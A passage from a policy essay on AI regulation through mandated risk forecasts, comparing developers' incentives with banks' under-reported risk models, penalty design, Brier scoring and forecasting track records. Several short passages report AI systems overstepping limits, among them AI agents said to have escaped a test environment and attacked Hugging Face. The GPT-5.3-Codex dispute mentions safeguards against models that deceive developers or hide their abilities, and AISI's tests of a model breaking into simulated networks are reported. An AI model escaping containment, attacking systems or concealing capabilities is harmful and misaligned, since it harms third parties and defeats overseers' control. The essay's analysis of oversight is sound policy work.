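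California's Office of Emergency Services is in a weaker position. It receives developers' confidential risk summaries, but SB 53 doesn't require it to employ anyone who can evaluate a model, and it can't order a developer to change anything. Even a summary that accurately describes a serious danger could therefore lead to no action.

Regulators should also decide who would act in an emergency and give those people the relevant pages early. If thieves stole Heron's successor, the police and national cybersecurity agencies would need to know what the model could do and how to recognise its use. They shouldn't have to ask for the safety framework on the day of the theft, as the FDIC's closing staff in effect had to ask for SVB's plan.

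Zhang's argument about fear also applies to the AI Office, which has never ordered a recall. If it concluded that a model should come off the market while millions of people were using it at work, it would face the same uncertainty and lobbying as a bank regulator in a panic. It could practise on smaller decisions first, such as requiring one more test or delaying a risky feature by two weeks. Developers would then have some reason to believe that a larger order was possible.

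### Private filings and public pressure

A company that files in private can admit a weakness without alarming customers or helping attackers. Filing in public gives it more reason to fix the weakness, but also more reason to hide it. Public pressure can be severe. SVB truthfully announced that it needed money to cover losses, and it failed two days later. Banks are an extreme case because depositors can all leave at once, but an AI developer that announced a serious gap in its security could attract thieves just as quickly.

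But confidentiality doesn't guarantee candour. SVB's plan had a confidential section for the FDIC and still left out how much cash the bank would need. Public sections don't always tell outsiders much either. In living wills, they are generally 20 to 80 pages long. Tetrick argued that they make a failure more predictable and so reduce panic, but Better Markets found them sparse and said they usually contained less information than the banks' ordinary financial reports. The FDIC now proposes to abolish the public sections of its own plans, which would make it even harder for outsiders to judge its reviews.

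Deciding item by item what to publish is better than making a whole document public or private. Heron's developer could publish the event, dates and probabilities in its forecast without helping anyone break into a network, and outsiders could later check whether the forecast was accurate. Only the supervisor and the assessor should see the methods the model used, the ways testers got around its filters and the unfinished parts of the theft protection.

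Publishing the forecast might prompt rivals to speed up when they see the date, and might tempt the developer to distort the figure to impress investors or avoid a scandal. The AI Office could reduce these risks by holding the forecast back for six months, but a shorter delay gives outsiders more time to object before the model arrives. It could also compare the published figure with the one in the company's internal plans, which would make distortion riskier for the developer.

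If some material stays private, the assessor should publish one sentence, which the company has no right to redact, on whether that material makes the risk look higher, lower or about the same. For Heron, it might read: "The evidence we saw in confidence suggests that the monitoring team misses more attacks than the public report implies." Customers, journalists and lawmakers would then know to press the company for an explanation, and attackers wouldn't learn how to get past the team.

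## Setting penalties without encouraging biased forecasts

A developer can ignore its own forecast if nothing depends on it. But if a high figure obliges the developer to spend money, it has a reason to report a low one. The trigger for Heron's theft protection has this problem. The developer must start a $21 million programme when it estimates a 10 percent chance of reaching the next tier within a year, so it could delay the expense by reporting 9 percent.

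Anthropic has felt this kind of pressure. Its original safety policy committed it to pause if a model became dangerous before the matching safeguards were ready. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the policy, said it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities" (Gallagher, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*). He did not believe this had led Anthropic to make unreasonable calls. Much more evidence comes from banks, whose own risk estimates have long helped determine how much capital they must hold.

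### Banks that modelled their own losses

In European stress tests, the European Banking Authority (EBA) gives large banks a hypothetical recession scenario, and each bank uses its own models to project its losses over three years. Supervisors challenge the projections, then use the results to help set each bank's capital requirement for the following year. A bank that projects smaller losses may be able to hold less capital and pay its shareholders more.

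*Modeling Your Stress Away* (Niepmann and Stebunovs, 2018) compared the 2014 and 2016 stress tests for 50 banks. A bank's projected losses can change between tests because its loans have changed, because the test assumes a different recession, or because the bank has changed the model it uses to project losses. These models are private, so the researchers estimated them from the projected loss rates that the EBA publishes for each bank by country, year and type of loan. They calculated how strongly each bank's projected losses responded to economic growth, unemployment and inflation, and could then run either year's estimated models on either year's test.

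| Models | Projected losses on the 2014 test | Projected losses on the 2016 test |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 models | €254 billion | €237 billion |
| 2016 models | €387 billion | €179 billion |

Each year's models projected the smallest losses on that year's test. If the banks had just become more optimistic, the 2016 models would have projected smaller losses on both tests. If the banks had kept their 2014 models, their projected losses in 2016 would have been about a third higher.

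The banks whose projected losses would have risen most under the new scenario also had the largest reductions from new models. Suppose a bank projected losses of €100 million in 2014. Under the 2016 scenario, its old model would project €130 million, but its new model projects €105 million, removing €25 million of the €30 million increase. Niepmann and Stebunovs found this pattern across the sample, even after allowing for changes in how risky the banks' loans were. For the ten banks that benefited most, the new models reduced projected losses by an average of 15 percent of core capital.

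These banks had the strongest incentive to adjust their models, and probably the best opportunity. The plain-language summary *How EU banks modelled their stress away* (Niepmann and Stebunovs, 2018) notes that the banks facing the largest increases relied more on complex internal models, where adjustments are hard to spot. The banks that adjusted most also had 2014 models that predicted real losses relatively well, so supervisors may have been watching them less closely.

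The method could exaggerate the pattern, because both sides of the comparison use the same estimate of what the old model would project under the new scenario. If that estimate is too high for one bank, the scenario will seem more harmful to the bank and the new model will seem more helpful. Kok (2018), in *Discussion Modelling Your Stress Away*, repeated the analysis at the European Central Bank. The result held in the figures banks first submitted, before supervisors asked for changes, but disappeared in most versions that used other economic variables.

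Investors' reactions are better evidence that the adjustments were real. In the two days after the EBA published the 2016 results, share prices and the price of insurance against default both rose more at banks whose new models had lowered their projected losses. If investors had thought the loans were safer, the insurance should have become cheaper. They apparently expected these banks to hold less capital, which is good for shareholders but bad for the banks' lenders.

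### Under-reporting when capital is short

Each bank also reports a daily trading loss that it expects to exceed on only one trading day in a hundred, and it must hold more capital if that figure is higher. The regulator can check the forecast quickly because each trading day produces a new result to compare with it. A quarter has about 63 trading days, so a bank that forecasts accurately should lose more than its reported figure 0.63 times a quarter on average. The expected rate is the same for cautious and reckless banks, since a reckless bank should report a larger figure.

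*The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) studied 497 quarterly records from large American, European and Canadian banks between 2002 and 2013. The banks averaged 0.54 breaches a quarter, close to what accurate reporting would produce. But when a bank's capital fell by one standard deviation, it had 1.17 more breaches in the following quarter. The study compared each bank with itself over time and allowed for shocks that hit every bank at once, so a permanently poor model or a general market crash can't explain the result. The link was stronger when the whole financial system was under stress, which is when supervisors most need accurate figures.

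Regulators place a bank with up to four breaches in a year in the "green" zone. At five it enters the "yellow" zone, where it faces closer scrutiny and must hold more capital for the same reported risk. Banks just over this line had almost five times as many breaches in the next quarter as banks just under it. Begley and colleagues think this is because a bank in the yellow zone already faces much of the penalty, so another breach adds less to it. Bad models can also cause repeated breaches, but model quality seems unlikely to drop abruptly between the fourth breach and the fifth.

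In *Banks' Next Top Model*, Sizova (2021) concluded from the records of 19 banks that the penalties were too weak and encouraged under-reporting. The latest international rules halve those penalties.

An AI regulator would have a harder job than bank supervisors, who can compare a bank's risk estimate with its actual losses about 250 times a year. Even with that scrutiny, banks under-report their risk. An AI developer might reach only one new tier in a year, which is far too little evidence to judge its honesty.

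### What close questioning changed

The 2016 stress test may have made banks safer even though some adjusted their models. *The disciplining effect of supervisory scrutiny in the EU-wide stress test* (Kok, Müller and colleagues, 2021) compared banks that took the test with banks that did not. It measured risk by the average weight that regulators' rules assign to a bank's loans, with riskier loans given higher weights. After the test, this average fell by 4.2 percentage points more at the tested banks.

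Kok and colleagues also had confidential records of how often and for how long supervisors had questioned each bank about its projections. According to a World Bank blog post on the study, the half of the banks that got more scrutiny reduced their risk by 5.6 percentage points more than the other half. The researchers found no such effect from higher capital requirements or from publishing the results.

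One reason for caution is that the tested banks were much larger than the others, although the result held when the researchers compared only banks of similar size. Another is that banks' own models help determine the risk weights, so a bank could lower its average by changing a model instead of its lending. This is less likely to be the whole explanation because the tested banks also looked safer on other measures, including default estimates by the ratings company Moody's. In the published version, Kok, Müller and colleagues (2023) added that scrutiny worked only at banks with a strong risk-management culture.

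The two studies of the 2016 test are compatible, because a bank's managers could understate its projected losses and still learn from months of questions about which of its loans were risky. This gives the AI Office a reason to question developers closely about their timeline estimates, even if it never fines anyone over them. But questioning may have the least effect on the companies that supervisors worry about most, so the office also needs a penalty that would deter them.

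### How large a fine would have to be

Suppose a regulator requires developers to spend $50 million on safeguards if they report more than a 25 percent chance of reaching a certain tier within a year. One developer privately puts its chance at 40 percent but is considering reporting 20 percent. The regulator will investigate the forecast only if the developer reaches the tier, and will then have a one in ten chance of proving that the developer under-reported.

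The developer therefore has a 4 percent chance of being fined (40 percent × 10 percent). If it cares only about money, a fine of F will deter it when:

0.04 × F > $50 million, so F > $1.25 billion.

The table shows how far the maximum fines fall short of this. Neither state requires a dated forecast, so their rows show only what fines of that size could achieve.

| Law | Maximum fine | Average cost of under-reporting (4 percent of the fine) |
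|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | $40,000 |
| New York RAISE Act, repeat violation | $3 million | $120,000 |
| EU AI Act, company with €20 billion turnover | €600 million | €24 million |

Under California's maximum fine, the developer would save $50 million and face an average fine of $40,000. Even if the state could prove every case in which the tier arrived, the average would rise to only $400,000. Assuming a euro is worth roughly a dollar, a European fine of €600 million would deter this developer if detection improved enough for the AI Office to prove about one such case in five.

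The example leaves out several incentives to report honestly. If the developer reaches the tier, it will probably have to buy the safeguards anyway. Under-reporting then saves it the $50 million only in the 60 percent of cases where it doesn't reach the tier, or $30 million on average, so a fine of $750 million would be enough. The safeguards may also protect the developer's own business. Its reputation could matter more than the fine. A developer that expected to lose $1.25 billion of sales if the regulator exposed it would have the same reason to be honest without any fine.

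Other omissions have the opposite effect. A fine may arrive years after the forecast, when the developer has more money and has already beaten its rivals to market. Begley and colleagues make a similar point about banks, which under-report risk when they are short of capital and may face the penalty when they have plenty.

The regulator could also punish an honest developer by mistake. A developer that sincerely reports a 20 percent chance of reaching the tier will reach it one time in five. If the regulator treats each of those cases as a lie, developers will protect themselves by reporting very wide ranges. The $1.25 billion fine is fair only if the regulator can distinguish dishonest forecasts from honest but inaccurate ones.

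### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public test of California's penalties concerned a promise about safeguards, not a forecast. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. Chief executive Sam Altman said it was the first model to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's safety framework.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had then broken its framework and therefore SB 53. According to the group, the framework required a model in that category to have special safeguards against misalignment, such as deceiving its developer or hiding its abilities, but OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place before the release. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI disputed the allegation.

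OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the safety report published with the model. OpenAI read the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only for a model that combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability in its tests, and that internal experts agreed. It also said it had no definitive way to measure the ability and relied on substitute tests.

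Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the wording didn't look ambiguous. The Midas Project said that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It also said OpenAI should have cleared up any confusion before the release. Gallagher, writing for the Midas Project, notes that OpenAI conceded in its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

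OpenAI's reading could be right, since reserving burdensome safeguards for models that can act alone for a long time would make sense. But OpenAI wrote the rule, interpreted it when it became inconvenient, and judged whether the model met the condition, using tests that it admitted were imperfect. No outside body had to agree to any of these steps before the release.

The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny an investigation. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that experts were again questioning whether OpenAI had properly implemented its misalignment safeguards, this time for models it used internally. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) describes a new allegation that the Midas Project made in September. OpenAI had published a separate framework in May to satisfy SB 53, promising to give each new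 model a risk tier in four categories, including loss of control. The Midas Project said OpenAI had since released three models, including GPT-6 Astra, without publishing a tier for any of them. OpenAI again said it was confident that it complied, and that its Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach.

This second allegation is easier to judge because anyone can check whether the published reports include a tier. OpenAI could have assigned tiers privately, but it did not say so in its reply, as Forlini reports it.

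California's announced actions against OpenAI have concerned a different event. In July, OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena in late September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued OpenAI in a San Francisco court on 16 November (Barmann, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*, 2026).

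The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by developing dangerous models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. Its title page cites California's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. This fits a Politico report, cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, that the attack fell outside SB 53's disclosure and enforcement rules. The lawsuit may bring a larger penalty than SB 53 could but is unlikely to settle what OpenAI's framework required for GPT-5.3-Codex.

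### Whether penalties reward vague promises

A vague promise is much harder to break than a specific one. If OpenAI's framework had promised only "appropriate safeguards" for high-risk models, the Midas Project would have had no rule to accuse it of breaking. Tyler Johnston, who founded the group, told Forlini that it is "totally up to them to choose what the rules are". A company that wants to avoid violations will therefore move its detailed promises out of the document the law enforces. Gallagher accuses Anthropic of doing this by writing a thinner framework for SB 53 and keeping its fuller policy voluntary.

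This evidence covers only two companies and comes largely from a group that campaigns against them. Both companies may have had other motives, and a $1 million fine is too small to explain much of their caution. They may worry more about headlines, or about private lawsuits that cite a broken promise. But raising the fine without changing anything else would give companies more reason to be vague.

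Minimum standards for frameworks, like those Gounardes proposed in New York, would help with this. Gallagher cites a counter-argument from the policy writer Dean Ball, who sees an advantage in SB 53 not prescribing standards because the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best ones.

A rule for interpreting ambiguous promises would avoid that problem, because the developer would still write its own standard. Courts often interpret an unclear insurance policy against the insurer that wrote it. Similarly, a regulator could apply the stricter reading of an unclear safety promise unless the developer had asked for a ruling before the release. OpenAI, for example, could have asked in January whether the safeguards depended on long-range autonomy. The regulator would need to answer within a fixed time, perhaps two weeks, or developers would fairly complain that it was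 delaying releases. The rule works only for promises with two plausible readings. It can't specify what "appropriate safeguards" are, so a mandate also needs minimum standards.

### Protecting honest forecasts and punishing concealment

A safe harbour, meaning a legal protection for forecasts that turn out wrong, makes developers more willing to write specific ones, but American securities law shows how it can fail. Since 1995, that law has protected forecasts that carry meaningful warnings. It also protects a forecast if shareholders can't prove that the company knew it was false. Several appeals courts have treated either condition as enough, so a company with good enough warnings may be protected even if it didn't believe the forecast. Many companies attach pages of boilerplate warnings. Appeals courts have repeatedly ruled that boilerplate doesn't count as a meaningful warning, but Cazier,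 McMullin and Treu found that judges were less likely to fault long, unspecific risk disclosures, so companies still have some reason to use it.

SB 53's exemption for honest and reasonable statements is a better design because it doesn't depend on warnings. A forecasting mandate could go further and protect only developers that record the test results they used, each forecaster's estimate and any later changes by managers. If the forecasters estimated 40 percent and the developer reported 20 percent, it would have to explain the difference.

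The regulator should then penalise concealment instead of error, which is fairer to honest developers and makes a smaller fine effective. In the earlier example, the regulator investigated only when the tier arrived, so the chance of a fine was 4 percent. If it inspects the records every year and proves one in ten cases of under-reporting, whether or not the tier arrives, that chance rises to 10 percent and the fine needed to deter the developer falls from $1.25 billion to $500 million.

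Developers may stop writing down their private estimates, or stop making them, as Coglianese and Lazer's model predicts. So the duty to keep records needs its own penalty, large enough that a developer never pays less by losing records than by producing them.

Regulators can also reward a developer for correcting its own forecast. Begley and colleagues cite work by the economists Kaplow and Shavell, who showed that an offender may prefer to report an offence and accept a guaranteed penalty if hiding it risks a larger one. A developer that raised its estimate from 20 to 40 percent before anyone asked could pay for the safeguards and a small late fee. If the regulator caught the low estimate first, the developer would face the full fine.

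### Common scenarios and supervisor-run models

A supervisor can reduce bias by giving every developer the same assumptions. The AI Office might ask each developer when it would reach the next tier if its computing budget doubled within a year, and when it would do so if the budget stayed the same. Developers could then no longer forecast a conveniently late date by assuming that their budgets would stop growing.

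The European stress tests also used common scenarios, and the banks still appear to have tailored their models to those scenarios. The regulator can make this harder by requiring developers to file their forecasting method before it announces the scenario. It can also use Niepmann and Stebunovs' approach and have each developer run last year's method on this year's data. If the old method gives 8 months and the new one gives 18, the developer should have to justify the change, for example by explaining that a training method stopped working.

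Niepmann and Stebunovs suggest having supervisors run the models themselves. The Federal Reserve does this for its published stress-test results, using the same model settings for every bank so that no bank can tailor them. But supervisors can be biased too. Niepmann and Stebunovs cite a study by Bird and co-authors, which found that the Federal Reserve appeared to tilt its published results in favour of large banks and against poorly capitalised ones. They also cite evidence that the results became predictable, which let some banks hold capital closer to the minimum.

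A supervisor-run model for AI would be much cruder than the Federal Reserve's, which can draw on decades of loan losses. Each developer has released only a handful of AI models and knows far more than the AI Office about what it will train next. The office's own forecast would be most useful for choosing which developers to question. If that forecast also automatically triggered the spending on safeguards, developers would gain less by lowering their own forecasts, but they would have a new reason to withhold the data the office relies on.

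### Protecting employees who report a false forecast

Employees can make penalties much more effective, because they may know that the filed figure differs from the one in internal plans. SB 53 protects whistleblowers, and the AI Office has a secure reporting channel. If such protection raised the chance of proving under-reporting from one in ten to one in two, whether or not the tier arrived, a fine of $100 million would deter the developer in the example. The AI Office could impose a fine that large on a company with a turnover of €20 billion, but the American states still could not.

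A one-in-two chance of detection is optimistic, because an employee has to know the private estimate, recognise that the filing contradicts it and be willing to risk a career in a small industry. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, whatever the reason, has probably made employees more reluctant to take that risk. A mandate can help by requiring the developer to show the final filing to everyone who contributed an estimate. Contributors would then find out if managers had halved their figure, and the developer couldn't easily work out which of them had reported it.

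Paying whistleblowers might also help. The SEC pays them between 10 and 30 percent of what it collects in large cases. Thirty percent of California's maximum fine would be $300,000, which is probably less than many researchers at frontier AI developers earn in a year. Thirty percent of a $100 million fine would be $30 million, enough to make up for a lost career but also to attract false accusations. The regulator would need the developer's records to check each claim, and should pay only when those records confirm it.

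## Scoring forecasts and keeping them current

Once a regulator has collected timeline estimates for a few years, it can compare them with what happened. It needs a scoring rule to make the comparison fair, and it needs recent estimates to act on in the meantime.

### The Brier score

The usual scoring rule for probability forecasts is the Brier score. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst possible scores 1, and a forecaster who always answers 50 percent gets 0.25.

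Suppose three developers estimate the chance that, by the end of the year, some company will have a model that breaks into five practice networks.

| Developer | Forecast | Score if it happens | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| B | 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| C | 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 |

A forecaster who cares only about the score does best by being honest. If a developer privately believes the chance is 40 percent and reports 40 percent, its expected score is:

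0.4 × (1 − 0.4)² + 0.6 × (0 − 0.4)² = 0.24

Suppose a developer believes an event is 40 percent likely. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, its expected score is 0.24 if it reports 40 percent and 0.28 if it reports 20 percent. The expected loss from misreporting is always the square of the difference between the belief and the report, here 0.2² or 0.04. A loss of 0.04 will hardly matter to a developer that can avoid $50 million of safeguards by reporting 20 percent. The score measures accuracy well, but the regulator still needs penalties to deter concealment.

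### Combining several forecasts

The mean of the three forecasts is 33 percent, which scores 0.44 if the event happens, while the developers' own scores average 0.49. Whatever the outcome, the mean forecast never scores worse than the average of the individual scores, and its advantage grows as the forecasters disagree more. It can easily score worse than the best individual forecast, as it does here against C's.

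The median is 30 percent and scores 0.49. It is attractive because one extreme forecast can't move it far. If C had said 99 percent, the mean would have risen to 46 percent, but the median would have stayed at 30.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives some evidence that pooling forecasts improves accuracy. In 2022 the institute ran a tournament for 169 subject experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. On the 38 questions answered so far, the median forecast was more accurate than individual forecasters by about one standard deviation.

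Adding forecasters to a pool does not always improve its forecasts. In a contest between professional forecasters and AI forecasting programs, or "bots", a team of the ten best bots finished 0.26 points per question behind the professionals, while a team of all 274 finished 12.08 points behind (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*).

Under a mandate, pooling forecasts works best within a company. Ten employees who have seen Heron's test results could each give an estimate, and the developer could file the median, highest and lowest. Pooling across companies, which the EU's signatories have discussed, hides which developer expects to reach its next tier first.

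### Telling skill from luck

C's good score doesn't show that C is a good forecaster. Suppose the true chance was 30 percent, so B was exactly right and C was far too high. C would still have had a 30 percent chance of beating B, because C scores better whenever the event happens.

More questions help, but slowly. If B and C each repeat their forecast on five independent questions, each with a true chance of 30 percent, C still finishes ahead about one time in six. After 20 questions, that falls to about one in twenty. But C's error is very large, and smaller errors are harder to detect. A forecaster who says 40 percent when the true chance is 30 will beat B after 20 questions nearly a quarter of the time. A developer that files one forecast a year for each of four risks needs five years to reach 20 questions, and they won't be independent, because one advance in training can move a model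 up several tiers at once.

Real contests have the same problem. Wilson found that if the professionals and the top ten bots were equally good, a gap like the one between them would appear by chance about 94 percent of the time. In the 2022 tournament, the differences between experts and superforecasters were also too small to distinguish from luck.

Reasonable forecasters can also score badly on a small sample of questions. At the start of 2025, a survey asked 421 people, many of them junior AI professionals, whether OpenAI would raise its risk ratings that year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the median answers as 60 percent for cybersecurity, 30 percent for chemical, biological and similar weapons, and 65 percent for model autonomy. All three ratings rose. The Brier scores are 0.16, 0.49 and 0.12. Their average is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25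 for answering 50 percent to every question, but three questions are too few to conclude much from. The survey also asked about a fourth rating, for persuasion, but OpenAI removed that category from its framework in April, so the question could never resolve. A regulator should make developers keep testing against the old definition of a tier until the open forecasts about it have resolved.

Regulators can get more outcomes to score forecasts against by asking for forecasts over shorter periods, such as the chance of reaching the tier within three months, and by avoiding rules that delay resolution. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland discusses a question on whether AI will help solve a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics. The body that awards the prize waits at least two years after publication,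 so a proof published in autumn 2026 can't settle the question before autumn 2028.

A good score on near-term questions is also little reason to trust a forecaster on rare disasters. In the 2022 tournament, the institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy so far and their estimates of long-term catastrophic risk. An accurate record on Heron's tiers would therefore be weak support for the developer's claim that the yearly chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack is 0.1 percent.

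### What checks of required forecasts found

Laws have required forecasts for decades, but researchers have seldom checked how the forecasts turned out. About 30 American states use integrated resource plans, in which electricity utilities forecast demand one or two decades ahead and propose how to meet it. When Carvallo, Larsen and colleagues (2016) set out to check these forecasts in *Load Forecasting in Electric Utility Integrated Resource Planning*, they found little or no earlier research on what came of the plans.

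A comparison of forecasts from 12 utilities in the western United States with later demand found that most of the errors were overestimates of growth. The 2008 recession accounts for some of this. American utilities also usually earn a return on what they build, which gives them a reason to forecast high demand.

More troubling, Carvallo and colleagues found no direct relationship between growth in demand and the generating capacity that utilities planned and bought. They concluded that accurate forecasts may matter less for these purchases than people generally believe, and that utilities should prioritize managing uncertainty over building more complex forecasting models. Utilities also buy capacity to replace old plants or meet renewable-energy rules, so this doesn't prove that they ignored their forecasts. But a regulator could easily spend years making a forecast more accurate even though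 it has little influence on the decision it is supposed to inform.

A regulator also can't assume that forecasts will keep erring in the same direction. *Long-Term Load and DER Forecasting*, by the energy research group ESIG, describes "unprecedented load growth" from data centres, factories and electric vehicles. An official who has learned to mark down every utility's forecast might now approve too few power stations.

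Environmental impact statements have a different weakness, which is that their predictions are often vague. American federal agencies must use these statements to predict the effects of major projects before approving them. Culhane's *The precision and accuracy of U.S. environmental impact statements* compared a sample of the predictions with what happened. Few were clearly wrong, but fewer than a third were clearly close to the actual impact. Many of the rest were too vague to be proved wrong.

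A British audit, *Auditing the Assessment of the Environmental Impacts of Planning Projects*, used site visits, interviews and documents to check 865 predictions from 28 projects. The auditors could check only 488 of them. They judged 79 percent of those to be accurate or nearly so, which is 44 percent of the total. An AI regulator should publish both the average score and the number of forecasts it couldn't score. Otherwise, developers could improve their record by writing more predictions that nobody can check.

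Bank stress tests are even harder to score, because their predictions apply only if a particular crisis occurs. The Federal Reserve's 2020 test included a hypothetical market shock that happened to resemble the real one that March. Two advocates for the banking industry used this resemblance to test the Federal Reserve's models in *The Fed’s stress-test models are inaccurate. Something has to change*. They want the Federal Reserve to open its models to public scrutiny, which is reasonable. But banks gain if the Federal Reserve decides its projected losses are too large, so the comparison should be checked by someone with no stake in it. The Federal Reserve also intervened heavily to calm markets that March, and the hypothetical shock included no such intervention. If actual losses were smaller than projected, the difference could reflect either errors in the models or the effect of the intervention.

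### When expecting to be judged helps

In 1999, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the many psychology experiments on how people think when they know they will have to justify themselves. They concluded that accountability improves thinking only under fairly specific conditions. Before forming an opinion, people need to know that they will have to explain it. They also need an audience that is well informed, interested in accuracy and legitimately entitled to ask, and whose views they don't already know.

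Otherwise, people tend to put their effort into looking right. *Making raters more accountable for their performance ratings* (1993) summarises Tetlock's earlier findings that people who know their audience's view shift towards it and may more often rationalise decisions they have already made, while people who don't know it think in more careful and complex ways. The effect may be worse at work than in a laboratory. In a simulated meeting described in *Do the Right Thing*, accountability could lead staff from several advertising agencies to emphasise information acceptable to their colleagues and clients over more accurate information.

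Lerner and Tetlock also favoured holding people accountable for how they reached a judgement rather than for how it turned out, but a later experiment complicates that advice. The organisers of a ten-month forecasting tournament randomly assigned more than a thousand people to answer for their reasoning, their accuracy, both or neither. Forecasters who were held accountable did better than those who weren't. Those judged on accuracy did better than those judged on reasoning, and their lead grew over time, although those judged on reasoning were better at sharing useful knowledge.

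The difference probably has to do with how often forecasters get feedback. Tournament forecasters found out every few weeks whether they had been right, so they could learn from a bad score. A developer may wait a year or more for each answer, and a single bad score could easily be bad luck. For the first few years, the AI Office should therefore question developers mostly about their reasoning, and give more weight to scores as outcomes accumulate.

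These experiments also suggest that Heron's developer should collect its employees' estimates before managers take a position, because after that employees will know which answer managers want. Similarly, if the AI Office makes its own estimate, it should withhold it until the developer has filed, because a developer that learns the office expects 8 months will find it safest to predict 8 months too.

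### How forecasts of AI capability have fared

Recent forecasts have mostly underestimated AI progress. The 2022 tournament included four questions about AI benchmarks that have since resolved. On average, experts had given the actual outcomes a probability of 24.6 percent and superforecasters 9.7 percent. The largest surprise came in July 2025, when AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Experts had given this a probability of 8.6 percent and superforecasters 2.3 percent.

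The same people expected too much of green technology, so their errors didn't come from general optimism or pessimism about technology. The superforecasters' median forecast was that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50.

The forecasts made at the start of 2025 covered only one year, and they were better.

| Question | At time of forecast | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Actual |
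|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

Forecasters were too optimistic about software, so it can't be assumed that AI will always beat forecasts. The largest benchmark miss was in cybersecurity. Epoch AI thinks that some forecasters failed to extend the existing trend and that others expected developers not to disclose high scores. The revenue forecast was off partly because the survey used an outdated figure for OpenAI, from August 2024. With the correct figure of about $6.4 billion for the three companies, typical growth assumptions would still have given at most about $19 billion, so the old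 data explain only part of the error.

One five-year forecast of AI progress was out of date almost at once. In a survey that closed on 20 December 2025, the median expert predicted that the best model would score 14 percent on a hard programming test in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed. The test's problems change over time, though, and a small set can give a lucky result.

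The same thing nearly happened while another survey was still open. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the institute asked experts how long a software task AI could complete 80 percent of the time by the end of the year, with length measured by the time a human expert takes. The median expert answered 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On 8 May, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

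Yet in the same survey, broad opinions had hardly moved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that 264 experts and superforecasters rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, then rated it again nine months later. The experts' average rose by 0.2 levels and the superforecasters' by 0.4. A yearly update may be enough for a question that broad, but a forecast about a particular test can need replacing within weeks.

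These forecasters were all outsiders. A developer knows what it is training, so it should forecast its own models more accurately, though it also has more reason to skew its forecasts. Regulators can use a trend line as a rough benchmark, because individual forecasters in the 2022 tournament failed to beat a simple formula that extended the current trend. The formula did well partly because many of the questions were about things that change slowly, so it is least reliable when progress speeds up.

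AI is making it cheaper to get good outside forecasts to compare with developers' own. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several models' accuracy is statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, notes that hiring a team of superforecasters used to cost thousands of dollars and take weeks. The AI Office could now run an outside forecast for every tier each Monday. These forecasts would lack the developer's private test results, and the office should avoid using a developer's own model to check that developer's filing. Alexander also notes that AI's ability to answer conditional questions, such as what happens if a computing budget doubles, still needs testing.

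### Eight months of cyber tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated company networks to test how well AI models can break in. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. The model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, and AISI couldn't say whether the model could attack a well-defended system.

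AISI then received a newer version of the same model. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, this version finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts and was the first model to solve a second range, "Cooling Tower".

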